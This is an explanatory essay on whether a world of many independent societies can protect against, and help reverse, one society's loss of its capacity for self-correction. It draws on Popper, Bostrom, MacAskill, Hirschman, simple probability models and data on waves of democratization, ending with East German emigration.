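# Many independent societies as a safeguard when one can no longer correct itself

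## What does it mean to rely on many societies to correct one?

Every society makes mistakes, and most have some means of noticing and correcting them. Newspapers report that a policy has failed, opponents attack it, voters or a parliament remove the people responsible, and their successors try something else. A society can lose these means through a coup, a slow capture of the courts and the press, or even a free vote. It then can't correct its old mistakes or undo the loss itself. Some philosophers have looked for a safeguard outside the society in trouble, in a world of many independent polities (self-governing political units, such as states). Some polities may stay open, meaning able to correct their mistakes, while others close, and the open ones may help a closed one to reopen by rivalry, example, refuge or force.

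### What a society needs in order to correct itself

In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that political theory since Plato had started from the wrong question, "Who should rule?" He proposed asking instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Democracies allow this because a majority vote can dismiss the government. Popper did not think that majorities are always or even usually right. He pointed out that the Athenians knew a popular vote could go wrong on the most serious matters and could give a leader the powers of a tyrant. As a precaution, they used ostracism to banish people who had been neither tried nor presumed guilty.

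Peaceful dismissal is one part of a society's capacity for correction. People have to discover a government's errors before they can dismiss it for them. Popper thought this was hard even with goodwill, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a large reform. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he favoured "piecemeal" reform of one institution at a time, since when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change had which effect.

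People must also be free to say what they have found. The same entry describes the Soviet collectivisation of agriculture, in which production fell steeply and some 10 million people died while the government ruthlessly suppressed criticism of its programmes. Correction also requires the power to replace rulers and policies, to which Popper's test applies. Finally, it requires the power to repair the procedures themselves.

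Popper opposed proportional representation because he thought it produces coalitions in which no party is clearly responsible, so voters cannot pass judgement on election day. He preferred something close to a two-party system. The encyclopedia replies that responsibility is also blurred in the United States, where different parties often control the presidency and Congress. Whoever is right, a country that has chosen its electoral system badly needs a lawful way to change it. *Karl Popper and the Really, Really Open Society* (2012), a blog post, extends the demand for open examination from policies and customs to whole political systems and social orders.

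A power to change every procedure includes the power to abolish elections. Popper noted that most constitutions allow even a vote against democracy if a large enough majority supports it, perhaps two thirds or three quarters. He argued that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. This is a principle for drafting constitutions, and it leaves open who will enforce it. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises the case in which the rulers who lose office are the ones who believe in democracy. Such an election passes Popper's test on the day it is held but may still be the last. Whether voters could later remove the winners therefore matters more than whom they can remove this year.

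### Bad policies and closed societies

According to the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, Popper denied that open institutions make a government's policies "right or wise". An open society can fight a foolish war or keep an unjust law for generations and remain open, because its citizens still have the means to reverse course. A closed society, as the term is used here, has lost its ability to correct itself and cannot restore it from within. Popper used the term more broadly, for societies marked by rigid hierarchy, tribal custom and unquestioning deference to authority, and his main example was Sparta.

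A government's record does not always show whether its society can correct itself. Matt Johnson, in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on China, where agricultural output doubled within four years after Deng Xiaoping's government disbanded the collective farms in 1978. A one-party state had dropped a ruinous policy without an election, but the change depended on who happened to hold power, and ordinary Chinese had no lawful way to force it. Johnson also takes from Fukuyama the "bad emperor problem", which is that nothing can stop a single all-powerful ruler from doing incalculable harm. A closed society may get a good emperor who corrects a great deal, but it has no remedy if the next one is bad.

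Most constitutional thought about this problem concerns checks inside one state. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution, wanted offices arranged so that officeholders' ambitions would restrain one another, and Popper likewise called for institutions that balance the rulers' power against other powers. Internal checks have legal authority, so a court can annul a decree and officials are legally bound to obey. But because these checks all sit inside the same state, a ruler who controls the army, the budget and judicial appointments may disable several of them together.

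A foreign state has its own army, newspapers and universities, and a ruler in another country cannot dismiss their staff. But the foreign state usually has no legal authority over that ruler. Relying on other societies therefore means accepting less authority in exchange for more independence. It is no substitute for domestic courts and elections, which work faster and with far fewer resources as long as they still function.

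### Survival and restoration

The hope that many societies are safer than one can rest on two different claims. The survival claim is that, among many independent societies, at least some will keep the ability to correct themselves. The stronger restoration claim is that those societies will help one that has lost this ability to regain it.

Suppose there are ten open states of ten million people each, and over fifty years three of them close. Their governments seal the borders, jam foreign broadcasts, grow enough food to do without trade and keep enough weapons to deter attack. The other seven still have free elections and a free press. The survival claim has held, since seven of the ten societies can still correct themselves. The restoration claim has failed, because nothing that happens in the seven reaches the three, where thirty million people live under governments they cannot remove.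 Both results could stay the same for another fifty years.

Over a long enough period, the survival claim depends on the restoration claim. Suppose that closure is permanent and that each of the ten open states has an independent 1 per cent chance of closing in any year. After a century, the chance that at least one is still open is about 99 per cent, although on average fewer than four are. After three centuries, the chance that any is still open is about 40 per cent. If closed states sometimes reopened, the number of open ones would not have to keep falling.

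The philosopher Will MacAskill has made an argument that is almost purely a survival claim. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he compared two ways of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The United States might build it alone, or a coalition of democracies might build it together. MacAskill said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during that period, but that even with only five countries, it is unlikely that all of them will.

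He also gave a reason to think each member would be safer inside the coalition. When the partners write the rules for the AI's conduct, they all have an interest in forbidding it to help a leader overthrow democracy in any member country. That would make closure less likely, but it would do little for a country that had already closed. The benefit of relying on five countries instead of one also depends on the assumption that the five would not fail for the same reason.

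### What other states do to a failing one

The opposite of a world of many polities is usually called a singleton, a name given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. A world in which all advanced cultures had come to accept fundamentally the same values could also qualify, even without conquest.

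Whether something is a singleton also depends on distance. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach, and many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom saw a case for a good singleton, which could solve problems of coordination that separate states may not be able to solve. In the fourth section of the paper he turned to the dangers. A state can go bad too, but when a singleton goes bad the whole civilisation goes with it. In a less coordinated world, moreover, several outside processes limit the damage when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system:

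- Other states may overtake it in competition.
- They may invade it or intervene in its affairs.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technology and scientific progress from elsewhere may eventually filter in.
- More flourishing societies may serve as a model and an inspiration for reform or revolution.

Bostrom wrote that none of these would operate in a bad singleton. This is true almost by definition, since a singleton has no rival to fall behind and no neighbour to invade it, and its subjects have nowhere else to go. No foreign laboratory makes the discoveries that its own scientists miss, and no other living society shows that things could be different. Bostrom allowed one exception, a good singleton that keeps a variety of societies within itself. This would help least if the singleton turned bad, because the variety would last only as long as the singleton chose to tolerate it. He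 also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable.

Bostrom's list is persuasive about what a singleton would lack. It is much weaker evidence that a world of many states will restore a closed one, and he did not offer it as such. He wrote of limiting the destructiveness of "certain kinds of failures", and every item on the list describes something that may happen. His examples are economic, but a society can close without stagnating, and while it prospers, competition puts little pressure on its rulers.

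Some of the processes also bring relief without correcting the society. Emigration rescues those who leave but may not change the government they leave behind, a question the economist Albert Hirschman analysed in terms of exit and voice. Imported technology may make a closed society richer and its police more effective. Foreign examples can inspire only people who hear of them, and rulers know this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sparta combined censorship at home with strict legal limits on contact with foreigners.

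### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill made a related proposal out of concern about value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. His examples, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, include the creation of a world government and the rise of a dominant AGI that follows fixed rules. Since people are probably wrong about some of their current values, he wanted a "morally exploratory world" that keeps its options open. It would have free speech, so that better ideas can spread, and fairly free migration, so that people can leave unattractive societies for better ones.

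It would also have a wide range of political experiments. MacAskill suggested charter cities, which have their own laws and institutions, and imagined Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones whose results people could compare.

Johnson objects that real people would have to live in these laboratories, and doubts that many would vote to join an anarchist experiment. He also argues that scholars can already compare existing societies and study past ones, and that democracy has proved itself well enough that it needs entrenching more than competition. His objection about residents is fair, at least where they cannot leave. But his point about comparison assumes the variety that MacAskill wants to protect, because scholars can compare societies only while they differ.

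MacAskill's best example has another weakness. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that the only political experiment he mentions with approval, Deng's cities in China, is local. In Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1979, average yearly income grew two-hundredfold in forty years. But the Chinese government created the zone and could have ended it. A state can learn from an experiment that its rulers permit, as it did in Shenzhen, but such an experiment doesn't protect anyone from the rulers themselves.

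The proposal also differs from Bostrom's list in its attitude to rivalry. Extracts in Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), show that MacAskill did not accept that a society is morally better because it grows faster or has more children. He thought that, if left alone, the ideologies that bring the most military power would suppress the rest. He therefore considered international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. The difficulty, which he called the lock-in paradox, is that some institutions must become permanent to keep everything else from doing so.

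Hanson, an economist, replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition among nations could itself freeze the world's values, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk. The objection is serious because the power protecting the many societies would then be the most likely to become a singleton. It is weaker against narrow rules that the societies enforce on one another. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript of the 2026 interview, MacAskill used the word "lock-out" for making a deliberately open-ended process permanent, and gave the United States Constitution, in its ideal form, as an example. This is close to Popper's position, in which almost everything is open to revision except the means of revising it.

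### Three conditions

The safeguard first requires several societies, each able to refuse what the others decide. Formal borders are not enough if one power can overrule the rest.

The societies must also not all fail from the same cause. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event, or one thing that all the units depend on, brings down several supposedly independent units together. Ten states that rely on one protector, or whose rulers all share a creed, may close within a few years of each other, and the 99 per cent in the example above would then not apply. Bostrom's singleton by agreement is the limiting case.

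Lastly, the societies need enough contact for one to affect another. Without it, the survival claim could still hold as long as at least one society stayed open, but the restoration claim could not.

Contact between societies can also stop their failures from being independent. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, around the time of his book, MacAskill said that what looks like moral convergence is often one powerful culture spreading across the world. His example was monogamy, which he said was the exception among past societies. Europeans spread it partly through colonial rule, but other countries also imitated the rich and powerful ones, including in ways that may have had little to do with those countries' success. Learning from a flourishing neighbour is the last process on Bostrom's list, and a country that does this can copy the neighbour's mistakes along with its remedies.

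## How much protection does having many societies give?

Much of the survival claim's appeal comes from a simple calculation. Suppose there are five societies, each with a 20 per cent chance of closing for good during the next century. If each closes or stays open regardless of the others, the chance that all five close is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. With only one society, the risk would be 625 times as large. These figures and the others below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real risks, but they show which assumptions matter most.

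### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers use the word redundancy for spare parts and systems that take over when others fail. The political scientist Martin Landau made the case for redundancy in government in an article for Public Administration Review. He described a flight on which the rudder had a fault. The pilot told him afterwards that the danger had been smaller than it looked, because other features of the aircraft could compensate. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He thought that overlap between two offices' duties can be worth its cost, though administrators tend to see it as waste, because one office may still act when the other fails. A world of independent societies would extend the same principle beyond the state.

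The usual reply is that redundancy does not protect against common-cause failures. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the crew could no longer move the rudder or the other control surfaces. The systems were meant to back each other up, but all three ran through the tail, so a fourth on the same route would not have helped.

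Societies can fail together in the same way. A single shock, such as conquest by one power or a hidden fault in AI models they all rely on, could close every society at once. If the example includes a separate 2 per cent chance per century of such a shock, the chance that all five close becomes 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.2^5), or about 2.03 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the shock.

| Number of societies | Chance that all close, separate causes only | Chance that all close, with the 2% shock |
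|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 50 | practically zero | 2.00% |

Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third societies. Going from five to fifty barely reduces the total risk, whereas halving the risk of the shock would bring the total risk for five societies down to about 1.03 per cent.

A shared cause can also be milder than a universal shock. Suppose that half of all centuries are calm, with a 5 per cent risk for each society, and half are dangerous, with a 35 per cent risk. The average risk is still 20 per cent, and within any one century the societies close independently of one another. But the chance that all five close in a given century rises to about 0.26 per cent, eight times the original figure, because their risks rise together.

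Landau's pilot had no second rudder, so he used parts of the aircraft that worked differently from the one that had failed. Societies would similarly need to differ in their constitutions, economies, creeds and allies, so that whatever stops one from correcting itself is less likely to stop another. Once there are a handful of societies, reducing what they have in common is better than adding more of the same kind.

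### If closure is permanent

If no closed society ever reopens, independence only delays the point at which all of them are closed, as the example of the ten states showed. If the 20 per cent risk recurs each century, each of the five societies has a 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent, chance of still being open after 20 centuries, and the chance that at least one is open is about 6 per cent.

Starting with fifty societies raises that chance to about 44 per cent. But once few open societies are likely to remain, doubling the initial number delays the fall in that chance by about three centuries. After 40 centuries, the chance that any of the fifty is open is below 1 per cent. The risk of a universal shock also accumulates. At 2 per cent a century, the chance of at least one in 20 centuries is about 33 per cent, however many societies there are.

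The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If it halved each century, from 20 per cent to 10 to 5 and so on, a society would have about a 65 per cent chance of staying open for ever. Some evidence suggests that open societies grow sturdier with age. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006), studied changes of regime between 1951 and 1998 and found that the longer a country had been a democracy, the less likely it was to become an autocracy. But half a century of data is weak evidence about the next twenty centuries, and a falling risk gives lasting protection only if it keeps falling towards zero. If it levels off above zero, lasting protection also requires some closed societies to reopen.

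### If open societies can reopen closed ones

A short equation shows how much reopening is enough. Let *o* be the share of societies that are open, *c* the rate at which open societies close, and *r* the rate at which open societies reopen closed ones. The open share then changes over time according to

do/dt = r·o(1 − o) − c·o

The first term is the gain from reopening. It contains both *o* and 1 − *o* because a reopening needs an open society to give help and a closed one to receive it. The second term is the loss from closure. If *r* is greater than *c*, the share stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *o* = 1 − *c*/*r*. Otherwise the share falls to zero.

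With a closing rate of 0.2 per century, roughly the 20 per cent risk used before, a reopening rate of 0.8 leaves 75 per cent of societies open in the long run, and a rate of 0.4 leaves 50 per cent. At 0.15, all societies end up closed. In the first two cases, individual societies keep closing and reopening, so different people live in open societies at different times.

When almost every society has closed, openness can recover only above a threshold, where each open society reopens more than one other, on average, before it closes. At a closing rate of 0.2 per century, an open society lasts five centuries on average. If it reopens others at a rate of 0.8 per century, it reopens an average of four in that time. If the reopening rate is 0.15, the average is only 0.75, and openness dies out as an infection does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

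Open societies can take many centuries to die out. If every society starts open and the reopening rate is 0.15, about 28 per cent are open after ten centuries and 13 per cent after twenty. People in such a world could see closed societies reopen now and then and mistake this for proof that the safeguard works.

The ecologist Richard Levins introduced the model in 1969 to describe insect pests in farmland. He treated each field as either occupied or empty. Local populations die out, but insects from occupied fields colonise empty ones, so the species can persist across the region even though no single population lasts. Conservation biologists, who have since built on the model, need the local extinctions to happen at different times, because if one drought kills every population in the same summer, no insects are left to recolonise the fields. Likewise, when *o* = 0 in the equation, there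 is no open society to reopen the others, so the share stays at zero.

A closed state may conquer or subvert an open one, whereas an empty field does not attack a field occupied by insects. If closed societies close open ones through the same kind of contact, at a rate *k*, the model behaves as if the reopening rate were *r* − *k*. With *r* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.4, the open share settles at 50 per cent instead of 75, and the open share falls to zero once *k* reaches 0.6. More contact therefore helps only if it spreads openness more readily than closure. Experiments on how connected groups should be have looked at a related trade-off.

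The equation also gives every society the same weight and the same chance of reaching every other. But a continental power has more influence than a microstate, and a closed country surrounded by closed neighbours may get little help from open ones an ocean away.

The equation describes average shares, but in a world of five societies, all five could close by chance. If the same rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are treated as chances for each society, all five end up closed after about 73 centuries on average, compared with 11 if none could reopen. For fifty societies, the average wait is more than a trillion centuries. So where reopening works, having many societies gives very strong protection against separate failures. A universal shock with a 2 per cent chance per century removes nearly all of that protection, because it arrives after 50 centuries on average however many societies there are.

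### Do societies change independently?

Political scientists have no direct measure of a society's capacity for correction, so the available tests use democracy as a rough stand-in. Many of the autocracies in the data later became democracies through their own people's efforts, so they were never closed in the strict sense. But if even ordinary changes of regime come in clusters, it would be rash to assume that permanent closures would not.

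Transitions to and from democracy come in clusters. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, traced sovereign states from the early nineteenth century to 2000. Democracy spread quickly in the early 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1990s, and many of the reversals came in the 1930s and the 1950s. Little changed between these periods. Of the 53 countries that were democracies in 1960, 45 were still democracies in 1990, and 54 of the 70 that were not were still under authoritarian rule.

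Changes of regime also cluster geographically. Gleditsch and Ward calculated that since 1815 a randomly chosen country has had about a 0.75 probability of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were, and 0.14 if most were not. In any one year, an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy was below 1.5 per cent overall but above 10 per cent in the most democratic regions.

Neighbouring countries might be alike without influencing one another, for instance because they are equally rich. Brinks and Coppedge, in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, pointed out that several earlier studies could not distinguish diffusion from domestic causes that cluster by region. Gleditsch and Ward tried to separate the two with a transition model, which estimates how conditions change the yearly odds that an autocracy will survive and that a democracy will break down. They used 6,159 observations, each for one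 country in one year, and allowed for income, economic growth, civil war, years of peace and the worldwide share of democracies.

Neighbours still had an influence. Autocracies were less likely to last when more of the countries within 500 kilometres were democracies, and even less likely when one of those countries had just become democratic. This supports the central assumption of the reopening equation, that closed societies reopen faster when more of the others are open.

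The estimate for democracies also suggests mutual support, with fewer breakdowns where more neighbours were democratic. (One sentence in the article says the opposite, but the coefficient is negative, which means fewer breakdowns under the article's coding.) If so, the closing rate rises as open societies disappear, rather than staying constant as the equation assumes. A setback large enough to close several of them could then start a decline that the rest would not otherwise have suffered.

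### Great powers as a common cause

Boix argues that the clusters occurred when they did because great powers interfere in the politics of smaller states. They do so to keep allies loyal and to stop the spread of ideas that could threaten their own institutions. From 1815 to 1848, the authoritarian powers of the Holy Alliance acted together in Europe to put down liberal uprisings in Naples, Piedmont, Spain, Poland and elsewhere. After 1990, a single democratic power dominated, and democracy spread. The share of states that were liberal democracies was highest under democratic dominance and lowest under the Holy Alliance.

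The pattern was more mixed during the Cold War. Boix argues that when rival blocs compete, a democratic power will often back dictators in poor countries because it fears that an open election or a revolution would hand the country to the other side. The United States did this in Latin America and South Asia, but in the late 1980s it favoured democracy in South Korea and Taiwan, which had grown rich. Having more than one great power does not by itself make smaller countries' fates independent, because a patron's strategy can push many of its clients in the same direction.

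A country's own income also helps explain how democratic it is, along with the influence of great powers. In Boix's data, which run from 1820 to 2000, doubling a country's income per head goes with a long-run rise of about 0.2 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, after he allows for fixed differences between countries and for events that affect all of them in the same year. Income gives each country some protection of its own, though world depressions can reduce many incomes at once.

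In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) argued that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, regardless of conditions in the affected countries or their neighbours. *Robustness Checks*, the statistical supplement to his article, relates countries' democracy scores to the American, Soviet and Nazi German shares of the leading states' power, controlling for income, growth, neighbours and each country's political history.

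If shares are measured as fractions of one, the estimates imply that a rise in the American share of one percentage point a year for five years goes with democracy scores about 0.12 points higher on a scale from −10 to 10. The same rise in the Soviet share goes with scores about 0.24 points lower, and in the German share about 0.31 points lower. The German result is the least secure because it rests on only 521 observations and is no longer distinguishable from zero in a version with yearly changes in power and the previous year's score. These effects are small for any one country, but they matter for independence because they reach many countries in the same years.

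Gunitsky extended the argument in a book, *Aftershocks* (2017). Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) reviewed it in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*. Gunitsky argues in the book that a rising power spreads its type of government by coercion, by inducements such as aid, and by the example of its success. David Edelstein asked whether domestic change might cause the shocks as well as result from them, since the Soviet Union collapsed partly from within. Another reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, doubted at first that the 1930s belonged on the list of shocks, because Germany never overtook the United States in power. These are good objections to Gunitsky's account of causes, but they do less to show that societies are independent, because regimes in many countries changed together whichever event came first.

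A shared cause can also open closed societies. Gleditsch and Ward note that for most of the Cold War the fear of Soviet intervention was generally enough to deter reform in Eastern Europe. When Mikhail Gorbachev let the region's governments go their own way, the dictatorships lost a support they had all relied on, and several fell in quick succession. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* generalises this sequence, proposing that a common economic or political shock first brings regimes down and that the diffusion of democracy between countries plays its part only afterwards. Recent research had cast doubt on such diffusion, including a study that found no evidence of pro-democracy protests spreading from country to country.

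If so, the yearly chance of reopening in the historical record partly reflects a few exceptional moments, and a planner who treated it as a steady rate would expect too much help in ordinary times. Some of the gains from those moments are also lost later. In a working paper, Gunitsky observed that waves of democracy have always ended in partial or total rollback. Edelstein's summary of the book suggests this is partly because a wave carries along countries that lack the institutions to sustain democracy once the early enthusiasm fades.

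### The present wave

The newest global figures show another cluster, this time of democratic losses. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) data, in which thousands of experts rate political institutions around the world. It counts a country as "autocratizing" when small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. In 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing and 18 were becoming more democratic. The number of autocratizing countries rose from 12 in 2005 to a record 50 in 2021, while the number becoming more democratic peaked at 73 in 1992.

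Independent changes at a constant rate would not produce swings of this size. If each of the 179 countries in the data had a constant one-in-six chance of being in decline in a given year, regardless of the others, the yearly total would average about 30 and nearly always lie between 20 and 40. Both 12 and 50 are far outside that range, so the odds must have shifted for many countries together. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was a great power, a new technology, imitation or something else.

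The number of declining countries can also fall for bad reasons. Russia and Türkiye left the list, Nord and colleagues note, because their autocracies had become stable. The report also states that a declining democracy is more likely to break down than to survive, since 15 of the 28 current cases that began as democracies have already broken down. That proportion is hard to interpret because it leaves out countries such as Brazil and Poland, which have reversed their decline and now count as democratizing, and because eight of the 13 survivors joined the list only in the past two years and may still break down.

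Ten of the 18 democratizing countries are reversing a recent decline in democracy. Five of those ten reversed course before democracy broke down, and three restored it soon after a breakdown, though one of the three, Zambia, is already declining again. These cases suggest that many declines can be reversed while they are recent, but they provide little evidence on whether a country can recover after a regime has had decades to remove its opponents.

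Sources differ on how alarming the present wave is. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) judges the decline to be substantial but also uncertain and limited. Staffan Lindberg, who edited the V-Dem report, has argued that the wave exceeds that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. But according to Re: Russia, he also finds that it is moving much more slowly than the twentieth century's waves and typically involves less violence and less complete control. A slower wave gives opponents more time to organise and other countries more time to respond.

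The world still had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, so the survival claim is in no immediate danger if we count countries. The outlook for restoration is worse, because large and rich countries account for much of the decline. Nord and colleagues find that the average level of liberal democracy has fallen by 10 per cent from its 2012 peak when all countries are weighted equally, by 30 per cent since 2003 when they are weighted by population, and by more than 36 per cent since 2000 when they are weighted by the size of their economies.

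The reopening equation counts every country equally. If a closed society's chance of reopening depends on the money, trade and prestige of the open ones, the economic measure is a better guide than the number of democracies, and the reopening rate may have fallen faster than that number suggests. Nord and colleagues attribute the latest sharp drop in the economic measure to the United States, which they no longer class as a liberal democracy, though they find its elections largely unaffected so far. If Boix and Gunitsky are right, a lasting decline in American democracy would also weaken democracy in countries that depend on American support or follow the American example.

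## Can people who leave a closed society force it to change?

A closed society can reopen only if its rulers face pressure they cannot suppress. Emigration might supply that pressure, and open societies would only need to let people in. If enough workers, taxpayers and conscripts leave, the rulers may reform to keep the rest. But the people who leave may also be the ones who would have caused the rulers the most trouble.

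Albert Hirschman examined both possibilities in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had fled Germany in 1933, and according to *Can the Refugee Speak?* (Heins, 2020), he recognised only much later how deeply exile had shaped his theory.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman began with organisations whose performance is getting worse, such as firms, schools or states. Their members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. He thought economists paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

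Exit works as a signal. When a firm's product gets worse, some customers buy elsewhere, and the managers see sales fall and look for the fault, even if nobody complains. But the managers must notice the loss, care about it, and have time to respond. Hirschman therefore thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose early departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose money keeps the firm going while it recovers.

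Leaving can also silence criticism. The parents who care most about a failing state school would complain the loudest, but they are also likely to be the first to move their children to a private one. Officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman compared this to hydraulics, since releasing pressure through exit leaves less to drive "voice", his term for complaint and protest. He noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and called this a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

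Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people stay and try to improve an organisation when they could leave it. It can keep the most critical members in the organisation long enough for their complaints to have an effect. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that Hirschman could use loyalty to explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so some leave and speak out while others stay in silence. Both groups matter in a closed society, where exiles may campaign from abroad and most people at home may say nothing.

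Political scientists still disagree about whether protest has any force when people cannot leave. In a formal model published in 2017, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder start with a government that takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or accept the loss. The government gives it back only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen has a realistic option to leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market. Governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. Most workers could not make this threat, and they would have even less influence over a government that could replace them with AI.

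The model assumes that citizens have already organised, which is usually the hardest part of protest. People who cannot escape a problem have a stronger reason to organise against it. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, for instance, a few protests may quickly become many, because nobody can do without water and few can move away. On this view, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, the most vocal people leave, and the rest are too few or too disorganised to replace them. Many dictatorships are in this middle position because a determined minority can cross their borders.

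### Choosing a government by moving

Economists have a more optimistic theory of exit, which they developed for suburbs. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, wanted to know how a government could find out what its residents would pay for schools, parks or police. If it asks them, they have a reason to understate their wishes and let others bear the cost. Tiebout's answer was that people reveal their wishes when they choose where to live. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household can come to what it wants. His model rests on seven assumptions:

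- People can move freely and go wherever the mix of taxes and services suits them best.
- They know how the communities differ and act on that knowledge.
- They have many communities to choose from.
- Jobs do not tie them down, as if everyone lived on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm its neighbours.
- Each community has an ideal size, because something it needs, such as land, is limited.
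- Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to shed them.

The rulers of a closed society use border guards and censorship to try to defeat Tiebout's first two assumptions, that people can move freely and that they know what other communities offer. The sixth, that each community has an optimal size, causes difficulty even where borders are open. Tiebout imagined a town that suits 13,000 people who together need 500 yards of beach. If the town has only 600 yards, it cannot take in twice as many people on the same terms, and latecomers must settle for their next choice. Refugees likewise depend on whether other countries have room for them or are willing to take them in.

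The governments in Tiebout's model also never improve. Each keeps a fixed pattern of taxes and spending while households move to the ones they prefer, and the successful ones are "adopted by" the economic system without adapting to anyone. In such a world, many people would get better government by moving, but a bad government would not improve when its residents left.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people have more reason to inform themselves when they choose where to live than when they vote. A single vote has almost no chance of deciding an election, so most voters have little reason to study politics or question their own biases. People who "vote with their feet" get the government they choose, so they have more reason to do both. Somin uses this difference to argue for federal constitutions in *Foot Voting, Political Ignorance, and Constitutional Design* (2012), and has also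 used it to argue against world government.

*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 American households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can make local governments compete, which benefits even residents who never compare them. But this requires governments that want to keep their well-informed residents, and a dictator may be glad to see them leave.

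Somin (2013), in *Of Parties, Moving Costs, Hedgehogs, and Foxes*, concedes that nobody can eliminate the costs of moving and that some problems need national or even global action. His argument that people choosing where to live have an incentive to inform themselves is convincing for a family choosing between two American states, which can look up taxes and school results in both. Someone whose government censors foreign news has the same incentive but far less chance of finding out. Even perfect information would only make people likely to choose well, and the argument doesn't establish what happens to the country they leave.

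### East Germany before 1989

East Germany is the best-documented test of Hirschman's theory. In the first few years after its founding in 1949, about 250,000 people a year left for West Germany, most of them young and well educated. At least three million people moved west between 1945 and 1961.

Emigration put East Germany's rulers under severe pressure, but they found it easier to stop people from leaving than to reform. They outlawed emigration in 1952 and fortified the border with West Germany, though people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In August 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 people a year.

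For most of the next two decades, the government let out mainly pensioners and sick or disabled people. It also expelled prominent critics, such as the songwriter Wolf Biermann in 1976. Anyone else had to apply for an exit visa. Officials usually rejected a first application to test the applicant's resolve. Applicants and their relatives might lose jobs or university places, and the secret police, the Stasi, harassed them.

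East Germany's penalties for applying to emigrate made the visa system a source of information. Many East Germans hid their opinions so well that even the Stasi could not tell who might one day join a protest, but people who kept applying despite the penalties showed that they might. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, based on more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications, finds that open opposition made both approval and punishment more likely. Pensioners were more likely than others to be approved, and professionals were less likely. The government was letting people leave if it feared them or had to support them, and keeping those it needed.

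In 1983 East Germany lost some of its control over emigration. It was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered it two loans of one billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed it to make concessions. New rules in September let people with relatives abroad apply to leave, and East Germans claimed even very distant ones. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, some 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

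In *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), the political scientist Hans Lueders uses this wave to measure how emigration affected the places people left. Lueders split East German counties into those above and below the median for emigration in 1984, then compared how crime changed in the two groups. The state's crime records are useful here because they included political offences such as insulting the government and trying to cross the border.

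At first the regime got what it wanted. In 1985, attempts to cross the border fell by about 15 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and other political crimes fell by about 13 per cent. From 1987 the effect on border crime reversed. Averaged over the years after the wave, border crime rose by more than 200 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, and petitions about exit visas rose by about 51 per cent. Nationwide, the number of people involved in border offences rose from about 5,000 a year to more than 13,200.

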